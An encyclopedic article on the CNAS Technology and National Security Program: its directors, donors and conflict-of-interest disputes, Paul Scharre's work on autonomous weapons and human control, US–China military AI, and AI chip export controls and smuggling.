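# The CNAS Technology and National Security Program and Paul Scharre

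## What the program is, how it began and who has led it

The Technology and National Security Program, which CNAS also calls the Tech Program, is a research group at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Its staff study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect military power and the rivalry between the United States and China, and they write recommendations for American and allied governments. Ben FitzGerald started the program in 2013. Paul Scharre, its best-known former director, ran it from 2017 to 2021. He is a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official and is now executive vice president of CNAS. Vivek Chilukuri has run the program since October 2023.

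Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded CNAS in 2007. Both had worked in the Pentagon under President Clinton and returned to government in 2009 under President Obama, whose administration hired several CNAS employees for key positions. CNAS is bipartisan but has closer ties to the Democratic Party. ProPublica's *Center for a New American Security*, a database entry last updated in 2019, reports that James Mattis, a CNAS board member, and Elbridge Colby, a fellow, went to the Defense Department under President Trump. By February 2021, at least 16 former affiliates had joined the Biden administration, according to Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021).

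The program is one of several at CNAS, and its work overlaps with that of the others. The Defense program studies budgets, forces and war games, and it also includes a line of work called "AI and the Future of War", so the Tech Program is not the only one that covers military AI. Indo-Pacific Security covers China's foreign and security policy. Energy, Economics and Security covers sanctions, trade and investment restrictions, so it overlaps with the Tech Program on what technology China may buy. Researchers often publish under two or three of these programs at once.

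A few terms recur in the program's work. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are government rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

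### The 2013 launch and *Game Changers*

CNAS announced the program on 9 October 2013, in *Center for New American Security Establishes New Program on Technology* (2013). FitzGerald, an Australian who had set up the American business of the strategy consultancy Noetic, had joined five weeks earlier. The program grew out of CNAS's existing work on cyber security and internet freedom, and FitzGerald was to add manufacturing, technological innovation and the effect of technology on the people who make and carry out strategy. The announcement does not mention AI. His first two adjunct fellows (outside experts who usually have a job elsewhere) were Bob Butler and Peter Levin. Butler had been the Pentagon's first deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy and now worked for a data centre company. Levin had been chief technology officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs and ran a data firm.

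The first report, *Game Changers* by FitzGerald, Sayler and Brimley, had come out twelve days before, on 27 September 2013. It challenged the assumption that American forces would continue to have better technology than anyone else. Advanced technology was spreading quickly around the world, much of it through commercial markets, and the report warned that the American lead would not last "in the absence of sustained attention to both policy and investment choices". *Game Changers* drew on NeXTech, a Defense Department project that had used war games to explore how emerging technologies might change future wars, and tried to explain why some inventions upset the military balance while others only improve on what armies already have.

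They applied the question to five technologies: additive manufacturing (3D printing), autonomous drones, directed energy weapons such as lasers, cyber capabilities, and human performance modification (drugs or devices that make soldiers stronger or more alert). Their recommendations were procedural: Congress should require the Pentagon to report every year on all of its research and development, the Pentagon should set up a standing task force on next-generation technology, and the government should run a series of war games over several years on how technology might alter military competition.

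Cheney Peters and Krajewski, who reviewed the report for the Center for International Maritime Security, called it intriguing, but Cheney Peters thought that a good part of it would be "a familiar retread" for the site's regular readers. If the United States was at risk of losing its technological lead, the proposed annual report and task force would give officials more information about the problem but do little to fix it. FitzGerald's later work covered the defence industry and Pentagon procurement in more detail. In June 2014 he and Kelley Sayler published "Creative Disruption", on the future of the defence industry. In December 2016 the program released "Future Foundry", which, CNAS said at the time, called on the Pentagon to change its underlying technology strategy as well as its purchasing rules.

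The program's purpose has narrowed and hardened since 2013, when the worry was the spread of technology to everybody. CNAS's current page, *Technology & National Security*, gives the aim as helping American and allied policymakers to "responsibly win and manage" the competition with China over AI, biotechnology, digital infrastructure and quantum technology.

### The four directors

| Director | In post | Came from | Went to |
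|---|---|---|---|
| Ben FitzGerald | October 2013 to 2017 | Noetic, a strategy consultancy | Staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Paul Scharre | July 2017 to June 2021 | CNAS's Future of Warfare Initiative | Vice president and director of studies, CNAS |
| Martijn Rasser | June 2021 to April 2023 at the latest | CIA, then business; at CNAS from 2019 | Datenna, an intelligence company |
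| Vivek Chilukuri | Since October 2023 | Office of Senator Michael Bennet | Still in post |

After leaving the program, FitzGerald worked in most of the institutions he had written about. He worked for the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to CNAS's profile *Ben FitzGerald*, he then moved to the Pentagon and led the reorganisation of its office for buying weapons. He returned to CNAS in March 2019 as an adjunct in the Defense program. He has also been a partner at the investment firm Lupa, and in December 2023 Rebellion Defense, which sells software to the military, appointed him chief executive.

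Scharre joined CNAS in January 2014, three months after the Tech Program began, to direct the 20YY Warfare Initiative, a separate multiyear project on how emerging technologies would shape war. From 2008 to 2013 he had worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. At CNAS he worked on robotics and autonomy outside the Tech Program for three and a half years, and the two lines of research came under one director only when FitzGerald left. Urwitz's *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* (2017), the notice of his appointment on 17 July 2017, listed artificial intelligence first among the program's subjects.

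Later promotions moved Scharre out of the program and into CNAS's management. On 6 April 2021 CNAS made him vice president and director of studies, in charge of the whole centre's research agenda, publications and research staff. He still had that title in the spring of 2023, when he testified to a congressional commission on China. He then became executive vice president and for a time held both posts, according to CNAS's conference biography *Paul Scharre*. By September 2025 Katherine Kuzminski was director of studies, while Scharre was still executive vice president and still wrote about AI. A Tech Program report from after June 2021 is therefore not his work unless his name is on it, even though he supervised research across CNAS for some years.

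Rasser had been a fellow at CNAS for two years when he took over. According to CNAS's *Martijn Rasser Named Director of the Technology and National Security Program* (2021), he had studied foreign emerging technologies as a CIA intelligence officer, then served as chief of staff at the investment research firm Muddy Waters and director of analysis at the AI start-up Kyndi. By April 2023 he was running the American operations of Datenna, a company that works from open sources, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Martijn Rasser* (2023). He later joined the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington policy group, as senior director for economy.

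Rasser has kept writing on the program's subjects. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objected that the government had no standard process for testing the security concern behind the order and no proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers. Officials designed export controls for goods and technology that cross a border, and Rasser thinks it is legally unsettled whether they cover a foreigner who queries a model on an American server.

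CNAS announced Chilukuri's appointment on 18 October 2023, at least six months after Rasser had left. He is the only one of the four whose previous career was mainly in Congress and diplomacy. He had been a senior aide to Bennet, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and worked on technology and broadband legislation. Before that, he advised an under secretary of state on civilian security, democracy and human rights.

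### How the program works

A think tank program can affect decisions only by persuading the people who make them. Donors fund the CNAS program, some by giving to CNAS in general and others by paying for work on a particular subject. The director uses the money to hire a small staff, who write reports, brief officials, hold events and give evidence to Congress. Scharre and FitzGerald have both testified at hearings.

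CNAS also uses task forces, a more elaborate arrangement in which former officials, executives and academics hold a series of meetings and lend their standing to the papers that CNAS publishes. William Lynn, a former deputy secretary of defence, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO's forces, chaired the task force behind "Creative Disruption". Robert Work, another former deputy secretary and once chief executive of CNAS, co-chaired a later Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security. CNAS's list of its members in August 2021 included the head of policy research at OpenAI, a policy lead from Google, people from Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Booz Allen, and professors from Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. Such a group knows far more about the technology than a few staff researchers could, but it also brings companies into the discussions that shape advice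 to their regulators and customers.

Adjunct fellows extend the program's reach in the same way and outnumber its employees. In December 2026 the program's page listed 33 people, 22 of them adjuncts. One adjunct is Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic. CNAS lists his Anthropic post beside his name.

CNAS policy encourages movement between the center and government. Staff may advise political campaigns in their own time, and CNAS describes such engagement in its guidelines as "core to the Center's impact since its inception". Researchers who take government posts can carry out what they once recommended, while former officials on the staff know which recommendations an agency could adopt. According to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, however, the Defense Department in 2026 included CNAS among several think tanks with which it would restrict its ties,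 and barred service members from certain fellowships and courses starting that September.

### Who pays

CNAS publishes a list of its donors each year, grouped by the range of the amount given, but does not say which program the money supports. The table shows some of the larger donors for the year ending September 2024, as CNAS lists them.

| Size of gift | Companies | Governments | Foundations and individuals |
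|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Amazon, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Carnegie Corporation of New York, Open Philanthropy, Smith Richardson Foundation |
| $250,000 to $499,999 | Google | US European Command's Russia Strategic Initiative | Eric Schmidt, Roche Family Foundation |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Meta, Nvidia, Qualcomm | Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, Japan's embassy, Taiwan's representative office | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |

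The newer military technology firms Anduril and Palantir gave between $50,000 and $99,999 each. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. The donors do not all have the same interests. Northrop Grumman gains from a larger defence budget, while Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts chip exports.

Money from weapons makers has drawn most of the criticism. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, found that CNAS received $6.6 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, second only to the Atlantic Council. The institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at $1.42 million, again in second place. Both figures are minimum estimates. About 40% of the think tanks in the tracker disclose no donors, so a centre that publishes its list can rank above one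 that takes more money but doesn't disclose it.

For AI, though, the largest grants on public record come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its support for CNAS falls within its funding area for "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

Open Philanthropy began with a small planning grant of $24,350 to explore possible projects on AI governance. In October 2020 it gave $116,744 for Scharre's own work, according to its *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. A grant of $101,187 followed in September 2021. According to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*, it paid for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for confidence-building measures suited to military AI,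 meaning steps by which rival states reduce the chance of starting a war by accident.

The last two grants were much larger. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records $5,149,398 over three years from July 2022, and Good Ventures records a further $8,324,325, also over three years. The five grants come to about $13.7 million. Spread evenly, the last is worth nearly $2.8 million a year, about twice the minimum that the Quincy Institute could trace from all Pentagon contractors to the whole of CNAS in 2024. As a possible influence on the program's AI research, a funder worried about catastrophic risk therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the defence contractors.

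### The conflict-of-interest charge

The most detailed accusation came in February 2021 from the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises appointments to the executive branch. In its report, Brett Heinz and Erica Jung argued that CNAS had more than once broken a standard they attributed to its own leaders. Under that standard, CNAS could take defence money while writing about defence in general, but a conflict of interest arose when a publication dealt with a donor's specific product.

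In 2018 CNAS published a report suggesting that the Air Force buy "another 50 to 75" B-21 bombers. Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21, was among the largest donors to CNAS, and Heinz and Jung estimated that the extra sales would be worth $33 billion to $49 billion. The report did not mention the connection, and CNAS still had not added a disclosure almost four months after critics identified it, according to the Revolving Door Project's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021).

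In the other case, the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments that limits exports of missiles and large drones. With the Emirati embassy's approval, CNAS then included some of the findings in a public report that urged the Trump administration to loosen restrictions on drone exports. CNAS again did not disclose the payment in the report.

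CNAS answers such criticism by citing its general policy. It claims "strict intellectual independence" and sole editorial control, takes no institutional positions, and attributes every publication to its authors alone. CNAS sends each donor a letter stating that it accepts the gift on condition that it keeps full control over the content. It generally refuses anonymous gifts but makes exceptions for individuals.

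Defenders can also cite a statement by Campbell, but he made it twelve years before Heinz and Jung wrote, so it is not a reply to them. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nominations* hearing (2009), where Campbell was seeking confirmation as an assistant secretary of state, Senator Jim Webb asked him about possible conflicts of interest. Campbell answered that CNAS had "kept a very clear line" and that none of its publications touched on anything its corporate donors worked on. That may have been true of CNAS's first two years, but it was not true later, when CNAS recommended buying a donor's aircraft by name.

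CNAS promises that donors do not dictate what its authors write, and neither case proves that they did. An analyst with no link to Northrop Grumman might well have wanted more B-21s. But Heinz and Jung showed that neither report disclosed the money, which the promise does not address. An annual list of donors does not fix that omission, and the policy says only that CNAS "may" acknowledge donors elsewhere. The promise also leaves open who chooses the subject, since CNAS undertakes to spend gifts in line with donors' wishes.

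Neither case involved AI, but the same test applies to the program's work on AI. Sellitto's affiliation with Anthropic is public, and the company does not appear among the donors for 2024. But the program advises on rules that would bind Anthropic and its competitors. Any report that an adjunct in that position worked on would need to disclose the connection in the report itself.

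## Autonomous weapons, military AI and China, 2014 to 2021

Before he came to CNAS, Scharre helped to write Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed it on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report calling for a ban on "killer robots". No other country had yet announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Much of Scharre's early work at CNAS deals with questions that the directive left open, mainly how such weapons fail and how much human control is enough.

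### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when a weapon uses force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete an attack in the time its operators intended must stop the attack or request human input.

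Three kinds of weapon need only the Pentagon's ordinary approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected (on an unmanned vehicle, they must not pick new targets if they lose contact with the operator);
- autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, under human supervision, and do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

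For anything else, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive most of this review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the phrase about human judgment among the ambiguities that the Pentagon kept when it revised the directive in January 2023. The vagueness is useful because a missile battery and a torpedo need different kinds of control, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

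### The first papers on human control

At CNAS, Scharre ran the Ethical Autonomy Project with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. They published three papers in the spring of 2015, the last of which was a guide for United Nations delegates written with Kelley Sayler. In the first, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) tried to clarify the terminology. Governments had not agreed on what counted as an autonomous weapon, though some people were already calling for a ban.

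Their scheme classifies weapons by the human's role. With a person "in the loop", the weapon waits for approval before each attack. With a person "on the loop", it attacks by itself, but someone watches and can stop it. With the person "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems with an "on the loop" mode, mostly to shoot down incoming rockets and missiles.

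The second paper dealt with "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 had brought into the debate in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three conditions for it: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful; and designers and trainers have made sure that the operators can control the weapon. An ordinary homing missile can meet all three, even though nobody steers it after launch. Human Rights Watch wants a stricter standard that requires meaningful human control over each individual attack.

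### Why autonomous weapons would fail

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) examined how much harm an autonomous weapon could do when it failed, leaving law and ethics aside. He assumed that the weapon would work properly and lawfully most of the time. He defined its damage potential as the harm it could do before a person corrected it, which depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, speed and range, and on the delay between failure and correction.

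He compared four weapons that attack enemy radars and could all use the same sensor and targeting software. For each weapon, he imagined that the software mistook friendly or civilian objects for targets.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Result of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The operator | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target; the operator can stop firing |
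| Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a radar | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One wrong target per munition, anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | The operator | Hours | One missile astray; the operator can refuse the next attack |
| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | Repeated wrong attacks until the ammunition runs out |

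Better testing makes such errors rarer, but Scharre argued that it could not eliminate them. He relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, even if each individual fault was preventable. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that designers cannot foresee, and tight coupling lets a failure spread from part to part before anyone can react.

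Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two water pumps, someone had left a valve in the backup system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A second valve then stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

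Scharre's military example was the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 24 March, a Patriot misclassified a British Tornado as a missile, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot. Both crew members died. On 2 April, another battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of radio interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" without realising that in its current mode it would then fire automatically, and its missile hit an American F-18 and killed the pilot.

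The two accidents made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, but coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties near 60 batteries, so there were millions of possible encounters. The expected number of accidents is the chance of error in one encounter multiplied by the number of encounters. A commander who hears that a weapon is 99.99% safe may not realize that one error in 10,000 encounters would mean about 100 accidents in a million.

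Thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once, but autonomous weapons of the same type can all fail together because they run the same software. An enemy who finds a flaw can exploit it across the whole fleet. Scharre's worst case was mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons would attack their own side.

The last step in Scharre's argument concerned machines that react to other machines. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 10% within minutes. American regulators traced this "flash crash" to an automated sale that set off high-speed trading programs. They have since used "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 these tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre argued that two opposing fleets of autonomous weapons could set each other off in the same way, with no regulator to stop them, and called the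 result a "flash war".

Scharre wanted militaries to keep a person in the loop wherever communications allow, so that someone could stop a weapon between one attack and the next. The Army's C-RAM gun system, which protects bases from rockets and mortars, already worked this way. Software tracked the incoming round and kept the gun away from friendly aircraft, and a soldier pressed the button to fire. Scharre accepted supervised autonomy against massed missile attacks, which are too fast for human approval, and thought a drone out of contact might be allowed limited self-defence.

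The Patriot cases only partly support this remedy. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so human approval did not prevent the first accident. Scharre wrote that people were in the loop for both accidents, although by his own account the second battery fired automatically. He argues more convincingly that operators could stop the batteries afterwards, which prevented many more accidents. The flash crash is weaker evidence because its causes are still disputed, as he acknowledges.

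*AI and Autonomy in War*, by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, argues that the commonly feared problems with AI in war contribute little to the real risk of fratricide or civilian deaths, because a weapon is only one part of a larger process with other checks. This is a fair objection to fears of a lone robot out of control, but it is weaker when every weapon in a fleet shares the same error or a battle moves too fast for the other checks to work.

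### *Army of None* and the case for a ban

Scharre brought this work together in *Army of None* (2018), a book for general readers. In the introduction he recalls his time as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan, where a girl of about five or six walked past his sniper team to scout for the Taliban. Nobody on the team considered shooting her, but a machine that followed the laws of war exactly might have done so, because those laws set no minimum age for a combatant.

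Campaigners for a treaty would accept the lesson of that story but go further. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argued for a ban before armies acquire the weapons. It warned that a machine would struggle to tell civilians from fighters or to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and that courts might find nobody responsible if it killed unlawfully. Human Rights Watch also thought it wrong in principle to let machines decide who dies, and cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as proof that governments can prohibit a weapon before they use it.

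Scharre took these arguments seriously but doubted that a broad ban would hold. He concluded from the history of arms control that success depends on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it is, and how many countries have to cooperate. Autonomous weapons may be very useful when an enemy jams communications, and one country that cheated could gain an advantage over all that complied. Verification is also difficult because inspectors cannot see a weapon's programming from the outside, as he and Horowitz later wrote in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021).

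American officials disagreed about how to respond to a less scrupulous enemy. Scharre (2018) quoted two of them in slides for an October 2018 talk. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep humans in lethal decisions. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, feared that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it held back while other countries went ahead.

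Scharre discussed three narrower alternatives to a general ban: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, rules for how autonomous weapons behave, or a general principle of human judgment in war. He thought the first was more achievable because he doubted that such weapons had much military use. In 2016 he called their value "questionable, at best", since attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to approve each shot. The war in Ukraine has undermined that premise, because both armies now use small drones to hunt individual soldiers, and jamming gives them a reason to automate the last stage of the attack.

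Supporters of a treaty also answer doubts about verification with the example of the 1997 landmine treaty. It has no strong inspection system, and the United States, Russia and China never joined, yet it made mines much less acceptable and reduced their use for many years. The two sides therefore disagree partly about the purpose of a ban. Scharre judges it by whether it would restrain the major military powers in a war, while campaigners also value the stigma it creates.

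### Elsa Kania and *Battlefield Singularity*

The fear of a less restrained enemy raised the question of what China was actually planning. Elsa Kania, then an adjunct fellow, addressed it in *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), which CNAS published on 28 November 2017, four months after Scharre became director of the program. The report draws on open Chinese sources, such as official plans and the writings of military officers and strategists. Chinese scholars use the title phrase for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human control.

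China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had closely followed American projects and the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol. Some officers took the victory as a sign that AI could help with command decisions. Kania expected the PLA to use AI in unmanned vehicles, intelligence analysis, war games and training, information warfare, and support for commanders. The United States had an early lead in the technologies of information-age warfare, but Kania argued that perhaps neither country would gain a lasting lead in AI.

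She was right about the direction. In October 2017 Xi Jinping had told the PLA to speed up "intelligentisation", its term for the military use of AI and related technologies. Stokes (2024), a CNAS researcher, told a congressional commission that in 2020 China set a goal of faster progress on this by 2027, together with modern equipment and networks. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a donor to CNAS, has since found 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese defence contracts from 2023 and 2024.

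How well the systems work is much less certain. Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) found that weapons advertised as autonomous or "intelligentised" mostly built on existing Chinese strengths in drones and missiles, and that outsiders could hardly judge how sophisticated they were. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence experts described technical obstacles to using AI in war. Such open sources need careful reading, because an officer who writes about future wars may be promoting a favourite project, and one who complains that China is behind may be seeking funding.

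Kania later became an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS while she studied for a doctorate at Harvard.

### The "arms race" objection

Reports about a rival's plans may also encourage the competition they describe. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes cooperation look naive. This criticism could apply to CNAS, which introduced Kania (2017) on its website with Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

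Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for military AI. In "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" (2021), he argued that military spending on AI was too small to fit the usual definition, in which rivals drive up each other's arms budgets abnormally fast. He and Horowitz also called fears of an arms race "overblown" and compared the adoption of AI to that of computers. They worried instead about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each country cuts its testing short because it expects the other to deploy first.

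This only partly answers the objection. If fear of a rival's progress leads to poor testing, a report that exaggerates that progress can do harm whatever term its author uses. CNAS researchers therefore have a particular duty to distinguish what the PLA wants from what it can do. Kania did this more clearly in 2020 than CNAS did in its publicity for the 2017 report.

### The task force and confidence-building measures

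In March 2018 CNAS set up its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security under Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defence, and Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. CNAS renewed it in 2021. By then Work was also vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. The commission published its final report in March 2021.

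In January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre published their main proposal for reducing the danger, a set of confidence-building measures against accidental war. States can take such measures alone or together and, unlike arms control, the measures do not require them to give up a weapon. The two used Cold War agreements as their model, citing the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963 and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. The paper covers about a dozen options, which they presented as ideas to examine without formally endorsing them.

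One was an "international autonomous incidents agreement". If an American drone ship met a Chinese patrol in disputed waters, the Chinese captain would not know whether the drone would fire, or whether a sudden turn was an order from Washington or a software fault. Under the agreement, both countries would publish rules for how their autonomous vehicles behave, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and keep a hotline for incidents. One possible rule is that an autonomous vehicle never fires first but fires back if attacked. If every country adopted it, no vehicle would start a fight, and each navy would have a reason not to attack the other's vehicles. Each side could check that the other was following the rule by watching its vehicles, without inspecting their code.

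Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged the weaknesses of such rules, which countries break when the gain is large enough. In the First World War, submarine commanders ignored the old law on capturing ships because following it meant surfacing and exposing themselves. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet dangerous incidents continued. An agreement between major powers would also not deal with every risk. At a CNAS event in March 2021, Helen Toner of CSET listed the spread of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, such as autonomous drones, as a separate danger (CNAS transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021).

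Governments later adopted measures that resemble several of the proposals:

- **Human control of nuclear launches.** The United States, Britain and France committed themselves to this in 2022. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **A code of conduct.** In February 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. China was not among them.
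- **Official talks.** American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

None of the three limits what an autonomous ship or aircraft may do in a crisis, and by the end of 2024 no state had signed an autonomous incidents agreement. The nuclear commitments were also comparatively easy to make. Horowitz and Scharre had expected countries to sign only if they already intended to keep humans in control.

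Their paper was not the only influence on these decisions, but by 2022 one of its authors, Horowitz, was the Pentagon's first director of emerging capabilities policy. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported his comments on a possible update of Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon issued the new version in January 2023, while he was in that post. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide weapons through review, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Horowitz became a deputy assistant secretary of defense and returned to the University of Pennsylvania in 2025.

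### Military AI at CNAS in 2026

Scharre's second book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), covered the wider competition over AI, and other parts of CNAS took over much of the work on its military uses. Jacob Stokes of the Indo-Pacific Security program and Alexander Sullivan wrote the centre's 2023 report on military AI and China. In 2025 Stokes wrote "Averting AI Armageddon", on AI and nuclear weapons, with Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon policy chief, and two colleagues. "Behind the Front Line", published in September 2026, came from the Defense program.

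Directive 3000.09, the policy Scharre drafted, is being revised again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried rewrite could cut testing short or weaken human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the plans to set it up.

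Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about software that helps people choose targets rather than weapons that attack by themselves. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Scharre described a similar problem in 2016, writing that a Patriot operator who trusts the machine without question is in the loop "in name only".

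The Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), deals poorly with this problem because it excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets probably falls outside it. CSIS proposes to treat the whole chain from detecting a target to attacking it as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Scharre and Horowitz had complained eleven years earlier that nobody agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, and the Pentagon still has to decide what the term covers.

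## Chips and computing power, 2019 to 2026

Under Rasser, who joined CNAS in 2019, the program began to study what a country needs to build AI. He worked with Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen on an overall plan for American technology policy. According to CNAS's *U.S. National Technology Strategy*, the project examined how Washington should fund research, attract skilled immigrants, set technical standards and supply data and computing resources. It also covered ways to protect American advantages, including "targeted export controls and investment screening". The project, partly funded by an Air Force office, produced three reports: "Taking the Helm", "Trust the Process" and "From Plan to Action".

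Export controls were one policy among many until October 2022, when the Biden administration stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools to make them. In *Four Battlegrounds*, published four months later, Scharre named four things countries compete over in AI: data, compute, talent and institutions (the organisations that put the technology to use).

Compute looked the easiest of the four to control because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Nvidia has most of the market for AI chips. By contrast, anyone can copy a dataset, researchers move between countries, and no government can embargo another's institutions.

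But chips are small enough to smuggle, and people can use them remotely from another country. CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* drew attention to both problems in June 2023. Blacklisted Chinese organisations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had reportedly obtained restricted computing power by smuggling chips and by renting access to chips through the cloud.

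### How smugglers move chips

Tim Fist, who had spent five years as an engineer working on AI chips and software, led the program's first paper on smuggling, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). He wrote it with Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank. IAPS describes the paper's four recommendations as ways to understand and reduce large-scale smuggling. Fist and Grunewald argued that smuggling should surprise nobody, because demand was high and China had a long record of diverting American technology. They estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China illegally in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort.

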